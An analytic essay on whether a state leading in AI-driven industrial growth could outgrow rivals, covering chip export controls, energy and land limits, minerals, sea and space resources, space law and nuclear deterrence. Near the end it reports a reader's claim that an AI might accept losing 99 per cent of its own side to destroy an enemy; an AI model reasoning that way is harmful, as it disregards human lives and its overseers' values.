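The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), a White House paper, asks whether AI will divide the world as the Industrial Revolution did. It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, with China second and the EU third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. These private figures exaggerate the difference, since the Chinese state was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI in 2025. The United States had about 74 per cent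 of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

The paper excludes AGI from its scope, so its figures measure who is ahead in AI rather than whether growth will diverge. Its policy section is more relevant to outgrowing. The administration wants global dominance "through technology exports" and has formed Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Such a partnership could become the bloc Davidson describes, but selling AI to as many countries as possible is nearly the opposite of the hoarding he thinks outgrowing requires.

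### Chips, models and the gap today

The United States does hoard advanced AI chips, and has restricted their export to China since 2022. These controls are the best available test of whether a leader can make the effort that Davidson has in mind. Chips should be an easy case because only a handful of companies can make the best ones.

American policy has changed direction twice in a year. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Rules issued in January limited shipments to half the number sold to American customers and added a 25 per cent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. Then, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies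 from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The next day Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping the H200 or related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter.

The controls have leaked much as Davidson would predict. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months for permission to sell to China. The official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China* reports that Chinese laboratories reached banned Blackwell chips through foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical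 patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Blackwell hardware. The evidence is indirect but fits earlier claims by American officials.

China is also holding back chip imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong this autumn for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, because the government wants its tech companies to buy Chinese processors. This may slow Chinese AI for now, but a country that makes its own chips no longer depends on what the leader will sell. Beijing treats the controls as a hostile act. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry promising countermeasures to protect "national sovereignty, security, and development interests".

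The American lead in AI models has been much smaller than its lead in computing power. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. China was also among the seven, so it was at most 11 months behind. The estimate is a year old, and a model's rank is weak evidence of how quickly a country could automate its factories. But if China's industry also started 11 months late and output then doubled every year, the delay would give the United States less than a twofold advantage in output. At that pace, the controls would have to delay China by nearly seven years to give the United States 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output.

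## Would growth on Earth collide with rivals' territory and resources?

Premise 3 requires the leader to grow without taking anything its rivals hold. On Earth, that depends on how many times the leader's economy can double before it needs land or minerals that belong to others, or damages shared air and seas. Energy use gives the clearest estimate of that number. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit growth before materials do. Robots could in principle be made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as human bodies are, but releasing too much energy on Earth would overheat the planet.

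### How far the United States could grow at home

The United States uses about 3.1 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of energy, out of a world total that Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts at 20 TW. It has about 9.1 million square kilometres of land. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that a sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and that panels deliver about a fifth of this as electricity. Panels on the sunnier half of the country would then supply

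4.6 trillion m² × 200 W/m² × 0.2 = 184 TW

This is 59 times what the country uses now, or just under six doublings. If output doubles every year and energy use grows at the same rate, the panels will cover half the country in about six years.

Nuclear fission or fusion would need far less land than solar power but would heat the planet more. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. Solar panels add little heat because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Greenhouse gases now trap roughly 3 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 1,500 TW in total. American reactors would release as much heat after about nine doublings of the country's energy use.

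The table lists these limits next to the share of world output the United States would reach if it started with a quarter and no other economy grew.

| Doublings (years, if output doubles yearly) | US energy use | US land needed for solar | Waste heat if nuclear, per m² of the Earth | US share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 TW | 1% | 0.006 W | 25% |
| 3 | 25 TW | 7% | 0.05 W | 73% |
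| 6 | 200 TW | 54% | 0.4 W | 96% |
| 9 | 1,600 TW | over four times the country | 3.1 W | 99.4% |

Domestic solar power therefore gets the United States most of the way to outgrowing the world, but not to Davidson's 99 per cent. It would be enough to outgrow any single rival. Six doublings would increase the American lead over Russia from 15-fold to nearly a thousandfold.

These counts could be off by a doubling or two. Electric motors waste much less energy than combustion engines, so an economy that ran on electricity might have room for one more doubling. But about two-fifths of American land is farmland, and voters might not want to cover half the country in panels. If they allowed only a twentieth, the land for solar power would run out after two and a half doublings. Australia has almost as much land as the United States and far fewer people, so a bloc that included it would have room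 for nearly one more doubling.

Fission would also run short of fuel. At 200 TW, reactors of today's type would use up the world's known uranium deposits in less than a year. The leader would need breeder reactors, which get far more energy from each tonne of uranium, or a way to extract uranium from seawater. Fusion would avoid the shortage, but nobody has built a commercial fusion plant.

Davidson and Hadshar see room for world energy use to rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Even a thousandfold rise would require covering the Earth's entire surface, oceans included, with the kind of solar panels Binder assumes. Reactors producing that much power would release about 13 times as much heat as greenhouse gases now trap. The United States covers less than 2 per cent of the Earth, so a limit for the whole planet is also a poor guide to how far one country can grow inside its borders.

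### Minerals

Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the Earth has enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth.

An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines this claim metal by metal. As miners use up the best ore, they must dig and crush more rock for every tonne of metal. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. In a world economy ten times its present size, a tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment as it does now. A tonne of iron, the metal that matters most to an economy that builds factories, would take only 1.4 times as much.

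Ordinary rock contains every metal, but a country that tried to get its copper, nickel and gold from such rock at home would face what the geologist Brian Skinner called the mineralogical barrier. These metals occur either in separate grains of ore, which a mill can sort from the rest, or scattered atom by atom through common rock, with little in between. To extract the scattered atoms, a plant has to break the rock down chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver this way would cost more than the entire economy produces.

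Iron, aluminium and magnesium have no such barrier. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight, though it is thicker. The case for common rock therefore depends on substitution. The leader would build with abundant metals and save scarce ones for uses where nothing else works. This would be necessary because six doublings of the American economy would make the world economy about 17 times larger, well beyond the tenfold growth that the appendix covers.

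Binder's estimates are also global, and minerals that are plentiful worldwide may still lie outside the leading country. Manganese is as abundant as iron relative to demand, yet the United States imports all of its manganese ore. Indonesia mines about 60 per cent of the world's nickel. Dysprosium, which keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Most platinum-group metals come from South Africa, Zimbabwe and Norilsk in Russia. China and Russia, two likely rivals, therefore hold some of the minerals that are hardest to replace.

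Doing without rivals' minerals would slow the leader surprisingly little. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the economy's maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.75 a year, adding about three months to the time six doublings take. The same increase for iron, gold and most other ores would add a little over a year. These figures leave out the time needed to find deposits and open mines, which may well matter more than the equipment. But they suggest that the leader would have no good economic reason to fight over Russia's mines at Norilsk. Minerals remain a matter of trade as long as the leader accepts a refusal to sell. Seizing a mine on a rival's territory would threaten one of the rival's vital interests and save the leader perhaps a few months.

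Oil is more of a problem. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building a world economy five times as large would take roughly twice what remains. A leader that relied on oil would soon be bidding against everyone else for supplies from the Gulf and Russia. Gas and coal would last much longer, and chemical plants can turn either into liquid fuel, but burning them on this scale would severely damage the climate.

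### The open sea

Nearly half of the Earth's surface is high seas, which no country may claim as its own. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states the rights to resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores. Beyond that, any state may sail, fish and build installations, with due regard for others.

This would allow the leader to build floating solar farms. After covering half its land with panels, the United States would need to cover about 2 per cent of the high seas to double its energy supply again. Two further doublings would bring this to 14 per cent, an area more than three times the size of the United States. A few platforms would bother nobody, but farms on that scale would close fishing grounds and push ships onto longer routes, which would be hard to reconcile with the duty of "due regard" for other states' interests.

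Floating industry could also threaten rivals' nuclear deterrents, because thousands of platforms would give the leader places to put underwater sensors that might track missile submarines. A rival could not easily tell which platforms carried them. Rivals would worry most about platforms near the waters where their submarines patrol, so the leader could avoid much of the danger by building elsewhere.

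The seabed has stricter rules than the water above it. The convention calls the deep seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and puts mining there under the International Seabed Authority. The largest known deposit is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, where lumps of metal ore lie loose on the sea floor at depths of 4 to 6 kilometres and can be collected without drilling or blasting. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the lumps hold about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, and more than four times as much cobalt as land reserves do. In 2025 nobody was yet mining them commercially, and the Authority had not finished its mining rules.

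The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law lets its government license American companies to mine the deep seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing. China objected that this broke international law. Chinese and Russian organisations hold contracts to explore parts of the same zone, so an American company could mine an area that a rival expects to use. Naval patrols might make the resulting property dispute dangerous, but it would not threaten either government's survival, and the leader could settle it by sharing the zone or paying royalties.

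### Shared air and climate

Trade does not settle disputes over pollution, because pollution reaches people who never agreed to it. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal made Canada pay, and ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The International Court of Justice applied a similar duty to the climate in an advisory opinion of July 2025. A poorer state could cite either ruling to call the leader's growth an injury, though neither gives it much power over a leader that refuses to comply.

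Carbon dioxide would become a problem long before waste heat. If the United States met its first three doublings entirely with fossil fuels, it would be burning more fuel than the whole world does now. At one doubling a year, that would take three years, and most of the resulting warming would come well after that. Rivals would have to live with the warming for centuries, even if the United States then switched to solar power.

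Waste heat is easier to reverse, because the extra heating stops when the reactors shut down. It would also hurt the leader first. After nine doublings, American reactors would release about 175 watts for each square metre of American land, nearly as much as a sunny site receives from the sun. Winds would carry some of this heat away, but the United States would become unbearably hot before waste heat warmed the world as much as greenhouse gases do. The leader therefore has reason to stop short of nine doublings or to put its reactors at sea, though putting them at sea would shift more of the harm to other countries.

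A warmer climate would harm some rivals more than others. It would hurt farming in northern China, while parts of Siberia might benefit. A government would be most likely to treat the damage as a threat to a vital interest if it caused repeated crop failures or flooded major cities, which could happen even if the leader intended no harm.

### Factories in other countries

Binder writes that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere", since it needs no local workforce. The leader could rent desert in a friendly country, fill it with panels and robots, and pay the host a share of the output. This would relieve the land shortage at home, and it would also create assets abroad that the leader would want to protect.

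Where the growth happens matters more than how large it is. Russia would hardly mind solar farms in Australia, but it might object to robot factories in Kazakhstan. In 2013 Russia put heavy pressure on Ukraine not to sign a trade and association agreement with the European Union. When Ukraine's president backed out, protests drove him from office, and Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014. Historians disagree about how much the agreement mattered, since Russia also feared that Ukraine would join NATO. But the agreement took no Russian territory and still became part of a conflict over what Russia saw as its security.

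A factory that runs itself can also make weapons. Even if the host country welcomed it, a neighbouring rival would have to consider what the factory might produce in a crisis. The leader could reduce this risk by building far from rivals' borders. That would rule out some convenient sites but leave most of the world's deserts.

### Do growing states push outwards?

The political scientists Nazli Choucri and Robert North developed the best-known theory that growth leads to collision. In *Nations in Conflict* (1975), a study of six European powers between 1870 and 1914, they argued that a growing population with improving technology demands more resources than its territory can supply. The state then extends its activities abroad through trade, investment, colonies or armies, a tendency they called lateral pressure. When two states expand into the same places, each starts protecting its interests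 against the other, which can lead to arms races and rival alliances that raise the risk of war.

An industrial explosion would produce strong lateral pressure. The leader would run short of land within years, whereas the European powers expanded over decades. In Choucri and North's theory, this pressure can take peaceful forms as well as lead to conquest. The theory explains why growing states become entangled abroad better than it predicts which entanglements end in war.

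Richard Rosecrance argued in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) that states can buy what they need. Japan is his most striking example. In the 1930s it seized Manchuria and then much of China, partly to secure raw materials, and ended in ruin. After 1945 it had no empire and imported almost all its oil, yet its economy grew by nearly 10 per cent a year from the mid-1950s to 1973.

Japan doubled its output only two or three times in those years, under American military protection. China's record since 1978 is a harder test, because its economy has grown more than fortyfold, or by over five doublings. It bought iron ore from Australia and oil from the Gulf, and fought no major war for resources. But it also built a large navy and military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, which fits the pattern Choucri and North described. China's record shows that a country can avoid a great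 war while doubling its output about as many times as American land would allow, though it may still get into new disputes. However, China's growth was spread over more than 40 years, while an industrial explosion might take six.

Whether states choose trade also depends on how much they could gain by force. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that conquerors could extract much from modern industrial countries if they were ruthless enough, as Nazi Germany did in Western Europe. Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that this has become harder because companies now spread production across many countries. A conqueror that seizes a chip factory doesn't get the foreign suppliers the factory depends on.

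Automation weakens part of Brooks's case. Robots could work a captured mine without local workers, so occupation might be more profitable than it is now. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that a growing machine economy could trade with people who hold resources, or push them out or kill them, and "The GDP grows either way." Nuclear weapons still make seizing resources from Russia or China far too dangerous to be worthwhile. Countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection, and a rival that saw the leader seize one of them would conclude that it could be next.

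The leader may also find it harder to be a trading state than Japan did. As Davidson argues, it has to withhold its best technology to widen its lead, yet it would also be asking other countries to sell it minerals and lease it land. They could reasonably ask for robots in return. Many governments would accept medicines, consumer goods or cash instead, but any seller with something scarce could hold out for the technology, so premises 2 and 3 are in tension.

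### What restraint would cost

Most of the slowdown from avoiding a collision would come from the change in energy source. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year on today's mix of fuels, if plants run day and night and all output is reinvested. The rate falls to 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the prices projected for 2030. Six doublings would take about five years on today's mix, a little over eight on nuclear power and about nine on solar. The solar estimate is probably too favourable, since Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough.

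Four extra years would be a modest drawback if rivals had not automated, but the delay could undo the lead if they had. A rival that burned coal and grew at 0.79 would gain about one doubling on the leader every two years. China has plenty of coal, and its government might well burn it. The leader would then have to accept a narrower gap or pollute as well, unless the two could agree on limits.

Such an agreement might come too late. The conference that wrote the law of the sea lasted nine years, and the convention took another 12 to enter into force. In an economy that doubles every year, solar panels would cover 7 per cent of the United States after three years and more than half of it after six. So governments would have to negotiate over the sea and the atmosphere while a shortage of land still looked remote.

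The leader could therefore avoid collision during the first five or six doublings, provided it forgoes growth powered by cheap fossil fuels and accepts it when others refuse to sell. It would end that period far larger than any single nuclear rival, but still limited by its own land. To keep doubling on Earth, it would have to spread across the oceans, build on an enormous scale in other countries or heat the planet. Moving industry into space would avoid all three, if the leader could do it in time.

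## Could the leader take the resources of space without provoking war?

Space has enough energy for decades of explosive economic growth. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion. If world energy use doubled every year from today's 20 TW, it would take 44 years to match the Sun's whole output. No rival has factories or territory there, so premise 3 looks easier to satisfy in space than on land or at sea.

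The leader could not launch all of this industry from Earth. To match the 184 TW that panels on half of the United States would supply, it would need about 680 million tonnes of orbital panels, assuming they weighed a kilogram per square metre and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. Rockets carried about 2,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2024, according to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse. Launching the panels on SpaceX's Starship, at about 150 tonnes a flight, would take four and a half million flights. The leader would instead have to send robots to mine the Moon, asteroids or other planets and build factories there.

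That could take much longer than the six years or so before land runs short at home. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* estimates that a Dyson swarm, a large group of separate solar collectors in orbit, could match the world's 2019 power use within fifty years if it were based around Mars. That much power is a tenth of what the American panels would supply. Automated industry might be much faster, but the leader would probably reach its limits at home before space could help.

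### Locking in a lead and widening one

Davidson makes two claims about space in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world. One is that space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the United States takes 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, including the Sun's energy, while it still produces 90 per cent of world output. Even if its rivals later copied every machine it has, they would have at most the remaining 10 per cent of those resources.

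Davidson also claims that space could widen a lead, but only if the race for it is winner-takes-all. If each country takes resources in proportion to its output, a country with 60 per cent of world output gets 60 per cent of the resources, and its share doesn't change. To widen its lead, it would have to take, say, more than 90 per cent. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

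Making a lead permanent is the easier of the two, since the leader only has to hold what it takes. But it gives rivals more reason to object. A government that expected to catch up eventually might tolerate falling behind for a few decades, but it would have less reason to be patient if the division of the solar system fixed everyone's share permanently.

Davidson has also guessed that Earth has room for enough growth that the leader could win before anyone needed resources from space. The limits on American land and waste heat make this less likely, since six to nine doublings would leave the United States far from outgrowing its rivals if they were growing too.

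### Would the first to start take everything?

The best-known calculation of how fast industry could spread in space is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). They wanted to show that a civilisation could spread between galaxies, so they considered what physics allows rather than what anyone is likely to build. In their scenario, machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm.

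The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, where strong sunlight lets them deliver about 3 gigawatts at an efficiency of one third. A tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, which takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, so about a million tonnes can be lifted each year. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre, so a year's mining yields about 130 square kilometres of them. Making the collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years, and they then beam power back to Mercury to lift more material. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

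Those last four years are the hardest to believe. The swarm's power would reach about 10²⁴ watts. If a tenth of that became heat at Mercury, the planet's surface would have to reach about 12,000°C to radiate it away, twice as hot as the Sun's surface. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calls this kind of engineering fun but easy to criticise. Machines could avoid some of the heat by mining many small asteroids instead, but they would have to travel between them.

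Self-replicating machines alone don't make the race winner-takes-all. If the leader starts with 60 per cent of the equipment in space, and everyone's equipment doubles at the same rate until the resources run out, the leader ends up with 60 per cent of the resources. To get 90 per cent, it has to start about 2.6 doublings before everyone else. That is 31 months if equipment doubles every year, or 11 weeks if it doubles every month.

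A rival with the same machines would have little reason to wait that long, because it would lose so much by waiting. A large gap would therefore have to come from technology that the rival lacked and couldn't copy, so this argument depends on hoarding technology as much as the argument about growth on Earth does.

The small starting investment might even let a state with a weaker economy overtake the leader, if it put most of its effort into space while the leader was still building factories at home. But a square kilometre of panels is a small investment only for a state that already has robots able to run a mine on Mercury, and a rival that was behind in robots would probably be behind in mining robots too.

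### Scarce sites and blocked launches

The Moon has few good sites. A few places near its poles get sunlight almost all the time, and some craters nearby hold ice, from which a base could make fuel. There are typically fewer than ten of the best sites of each kind, each a few kilometres across. The first state to arrive could occupy them and leave others with worse sites. That would give it a head start but not a monopoly, because asteroids are numerous and all get sunlight. Orbits close to the Sun might matter more in the long run, since solar collectors there could shade those further out.

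A leader could take nearly all the resources of space if it stopped others from leaving Earth. Moorhouse examined whether filling low orbits with debris would do this. A rocket on its way to deep space spends only about eight minutes in the most crowded region, so at present he puts the risk at one destructive collision for every two million launches. Even in a runaway chain of collisions between satellites, known as Kessler syndrome, he finds on very pessimistic assumptions that 78 per cent of launches would get through, which would make each successful one about 28 per cent more expensive.

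Deliberate debris could be far worse. Moorhouse calculates that 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized grains might cause ten destructive collisions per launch on average. It would then take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of getting one rocket through. Forty Starship flights could carry that much debris, and he expects the cost to fall below a billion dollars before 2040. With 60,000 tonnes, the average would rise to 100 collisions per launch, and no realistic number of launches would be enough.

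These figures assume that every hit destroys the rocket, but shielding could prevent this. At orbital speeds, even a thin outer sheet of metal shatters a small fragment into a cloud, which a thicker wall behind the sheet can absorb. If shielding stopped 99 per cent of dangerous hits, the 60,000 tonnes would cause on average one destructive collision per launch instead of 100, and more than a third of rockets would survive. Moorhouse thinks rockets would probably be able to get through the debris. He adds that debris spreads out around the Earth, so there is no narrow passage to block, and that other states could attack the launch sites of anyone who tried to block access to space.

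In *Could space debris block access to outer space*, a discussion of his note, he wrote that debris seemed much less important to him after he looked into it, but that there could be better ways to block launches. The obvious ones, sabotaging rivals' launch sites and shooting down their rockets, are attacks, which outgrowing is meant to avoid. Winner-takes-all dynamics could therefore come from a long technological monopoly or from force, and only a monopoly is compatible with premise 3.

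### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty has been in force since October 1967. UNOOSA, the United Nations office for outer space, describes it as the basic framework of international space law. Three of its articles matter most here.

- Article I opens space to exploration and use by all states, with free access to every part of the Moon, planets and asteroids. States must use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries".
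- Article II forbids any nation to appropriate space or a celestial body, whether it claims sovereignty, uses or occupies the place, or tries some other way.
- Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from celestial bodies. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

A leader could take a great deal without openly breaking these rules. Under Article VIII, a state keeps ownership of whatever it launches or builds in space, so the leader could cover a crater with machines and own them all without claiming the ground. Article IX requires "due regard" for other states' interests and consultation before any activity that might cause harmful interference. These duties would restrain the leader, but they would also protect its machines from a latecomer that wanted to dig in the same crater.

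It is less clear whether a miner owns what it digs up. In 2015 the United States passed a law, now part of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, that entitles American citizens to possess and sell any space resource they recover, subject to the country's international obligations. An April 2020 executive order goes further and declares that the United States does not view space as a global commons. It also rejects the Moon Agreement, a treaty few countries have ratified, which treats the Moon's resources as a common heritage.

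Lawyers disagree about whether the 2015 act fits Article II. One article in The Space Review argues that it does not, because Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do, so a company may not appropriate anything its government may not. Another points out that the act defines a space resource as any non-living resource in place in space, which would include land. Defenders of the act usually compare taking space resources to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water, but this comparison is harder to sustain if someone takes an entire planet.

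About 60 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of American-led principles from 2020. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and that states may announce "safety zones" around their operations to avoid interference. Dennis O'Brien has argued that the accords are incompatible with international law because space is legally a common resource. Principium's *Finding new ways to share resources in space* (2022) disputes part of his case and treats the accords as one part of an evolving patchwork of rules.

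Neither China nor Russia has signed the accords. Russia's space agency responded to the 2020 order by accusing Washington of trying to expropriate outer space, and a commentator in China's state-run Global Times compared the accords to the enclosure of common land in Britain. The two countries plan their own lunar station, whose builders would also want to use local materials. China and Russia seem to object less to mining than to the United States writing the rules with its friends.

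The Outer Space Treaty would do little to restrain a leader in an industrial explosion. It sets no limit on how much of space's resources anyone may use, and has no court to decide what counts as "due regard". A state can leave on one year's notice, in which time an economy that doubles every year would double only once. States must open their stations on celestial bodies to visits from other parties on a reciprocal basis, but this does not cover collectors that orbit the Sun.

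### Plans for the Moon and for orbit

Current plans for space are tiny by comparison. In April 2026 the Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to travel there since 1972. Under a December 2025 executive order, NASA is to return Americans to the surface by 2028 and start building a permanent outpost by 2030. China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030 and to build a basic version of a lunar station with Russia by about 2035. The United States and China are both interested in the lunar south pole, so they may have to decide who can use the best sites there before anyone has self-replicating machines.

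The first plans to use space for AI on a large scale are for orbital data centres. Google intends to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test its AI chips in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. It has since described a goal of launching a million tonnes of these satellites a year, which would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. A million tonnes is about 500 times the payload that all rockets carried in 2024, yet 100 gigawatts is only about 3 per cent of present American energy use. China has also put computing satellites into orbit, starting with a group of 12 in May 2025.

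These projects would not give the leader a monopoly on space, and they would put much more of its economy in low orbit, where its rivals' weapons could reach it.

### How a laggard could object

A rival could see the leader's expansion begin, because rockets take off from a few large, fixed sites and satellites with infrared sensors detect their exhaust. Following the machines afterwards would be much harder. Astronomers still struggle to find asteroids hundreds of metres across, and solar collectors a millimetre thick could be almost invisible edge-on. A rival might know that the leader had launched thousands of robots without knowing whether they were mining a few asteroids or starting to build a swarm of collectors.

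A rival could also destroy satellites without matching the leader's technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that a state with missile defences already has much of what it needs. A missile that can carry an interceptor 2,000 kilometres across the Earth could lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up, high enough to reach many satellites. The state would also need to track its targets precisely. In November 2021, Russia blew up one of its own old satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris.

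A nuclear weapon would do more damage and need much less precision. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and over the following months their radiation disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. These included America's own communications satellite Telstar, launched the day after the test, and the first satellite of its ally Britain. A treaty banned nuclear tests in space the following year.

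In February 2024 the White House announced that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and American officials later described it as nuclear. Russia denied this, and in April 2024 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, while China abstained. But a state could cause the same kind of damage without placing a weapon in orbit. IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute, notes that the treaty's prohibitions do not apply to weapons that only pass through space, so the state could launch a nuclear warhead on an ordinary missile when it decided to use one.

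A threat of this kind is easier to believe than a threat against cities. An explosion in orbit need not kill anyone on the ground, and a rival with few satellites would lose far less than a leader with a million. However, the leader might retaliate on Earth, and losing satellites could make a wider war more likely. Moorhouse worries most about the satellites that detect nuclear launches and verify arms control agreements, because a state that lost them might find a first strike more appealing.

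Such attacks could stop the leader from using low orbit, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it from leaving Earth. Moorhouse's results apply equally to a rival's debris, and shielded rockets could probably get through it. Radiation from an explosion near the Earth would not reach factories on asteroids or around Mercury. A rival could therefore disrupt the expansion most while the leader's space industry still depended on launches and satellites near the Earth. Once the machines in space could sustain themselves, the rival could only threaten the leader's homeland, which its nuclear weapons could still destroy.

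### Is empty space a vital interest?

A leader could mine an asteroid without threatening a rival's territory or regime. The United States brought 382 kilograms of rock and soil back from the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and the Soviet Union neither contested its ownership nor threatened war over losing the race to the Moon. Rival claims in Antarctica have also stayed peaceful since a 1959 treaty froze them. However, neither case involved resources that could change the balance of power.

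Using those resources could affect other countries' vital interests more directly than taking them. A complete Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance would block the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The leader could leave a gap and lose almost none of the sun's energy, since the Earth's share is so small, but every other country would then depend on the leader to keep the gap open. Blocking 1 per cent of the Earth's sunlight would cool the planet nearly as strongly as greenhouse gases now warm it. A government would surely treat control over its harvests as a vital interest, even if nobody had crossed its borders.

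Industry in space could also serve as a weapon. Machines that can launch a million tonnes of rock from Mercury every year might be able to launch some of it at the Earth, and a beam that carries power between planets could damage satellites or missiles. Closer to Earth, the leader could hide interceptors among its orbiting data centres, and a missile shield in space might be a red line for rivals even if they accepted mining. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty would not resolve this problem, because it allows conventional weapons in orbit.

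A rival might also object just because of how much the leader was taking. Davidson notes that other countries could resist if they expected the leader to become strong enough to dominate them, and suggests that the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. Without such a promise, the leader would do better to start far from Earth, since rivals have less to fear from a mine on a distant asteroid than from a million satellites overhead. But the leader has a strong commercial reason to start in low orbit, where satellites can serve customers on Earth within a fraction of a second.

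## Would an outgrown nuclear power cease to matter?

Premise 4 is that an outgrown rival no longer limits the leader because it has become negligible. "Negligible" could mean that the rival produces a tiny share of world output, has little influence over other countries, or cannot do serious harm. Growth guarantees only the first. The rival's arsenal could destroy the same cities however small its share of output became, and most of the leader's people would probably still live within range of its missiles even if the leader moved most of its industry into space.

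### Wealth and lives

Suppose a rival can destroy 20 of the leader's cities and kill a million people in each. The leader has 340 million people, and those cities hold a tenth of its wealth. The leader's total wealth then grows a thousandfold, while those cities become ten times richer and the population stays the same.

| Effect of the attack | Before the growth | After the growth |
|---|---|---|
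| Share of wealth destroyed | 10% | 0.1% |
| Time to replace it | 5 years, growing 2% a year | half a day, doubling every year |
| People killed | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share of the population killed | 6% | 6% |

The economic loss almost disappears, because most of the new factories and solar farms are far from the cities, but the number of deaths doesn't change. Pricing the deaths makes little difference, because people pay more to avoid dying as they get richer. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million and raises that figure in line with incomes. At that price, 20 million deaths would cost over $260 trillion, more than all American households own today. If Americans became a thousand times richer, the cost would rise about a thousandfold.

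The table may also understate the economic damage, because a rival could aim at chip plants or ports instead of cities. If losing a few critical sites stopped growth for a year, an economy that had been doubling every year would be half as large as it would otherwise have been.

A leader that cared only about output might still accept such an attack. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, a reader argued that an AI might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because AI systems can run at many sites and recover from backups. The essay's author replied that a state that values its civilians is much easier to threaten, so it would attack only if it expected to win with almost no losses. The author also worried that automation gives governments a reason to care less about their civilians,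 because industry no longer needs them. An outgrown rival's deterrent therefore depends on how much the leader's government values its people.

### Russia and North Korea today

Russia and North Korea have already fallen far behind the United States and its allies economically, by factors of 15 and a thousand according to the figures Winter-Levy gave 80,000 Hours. That gap has given the United States and its allies little power to coerce either country.

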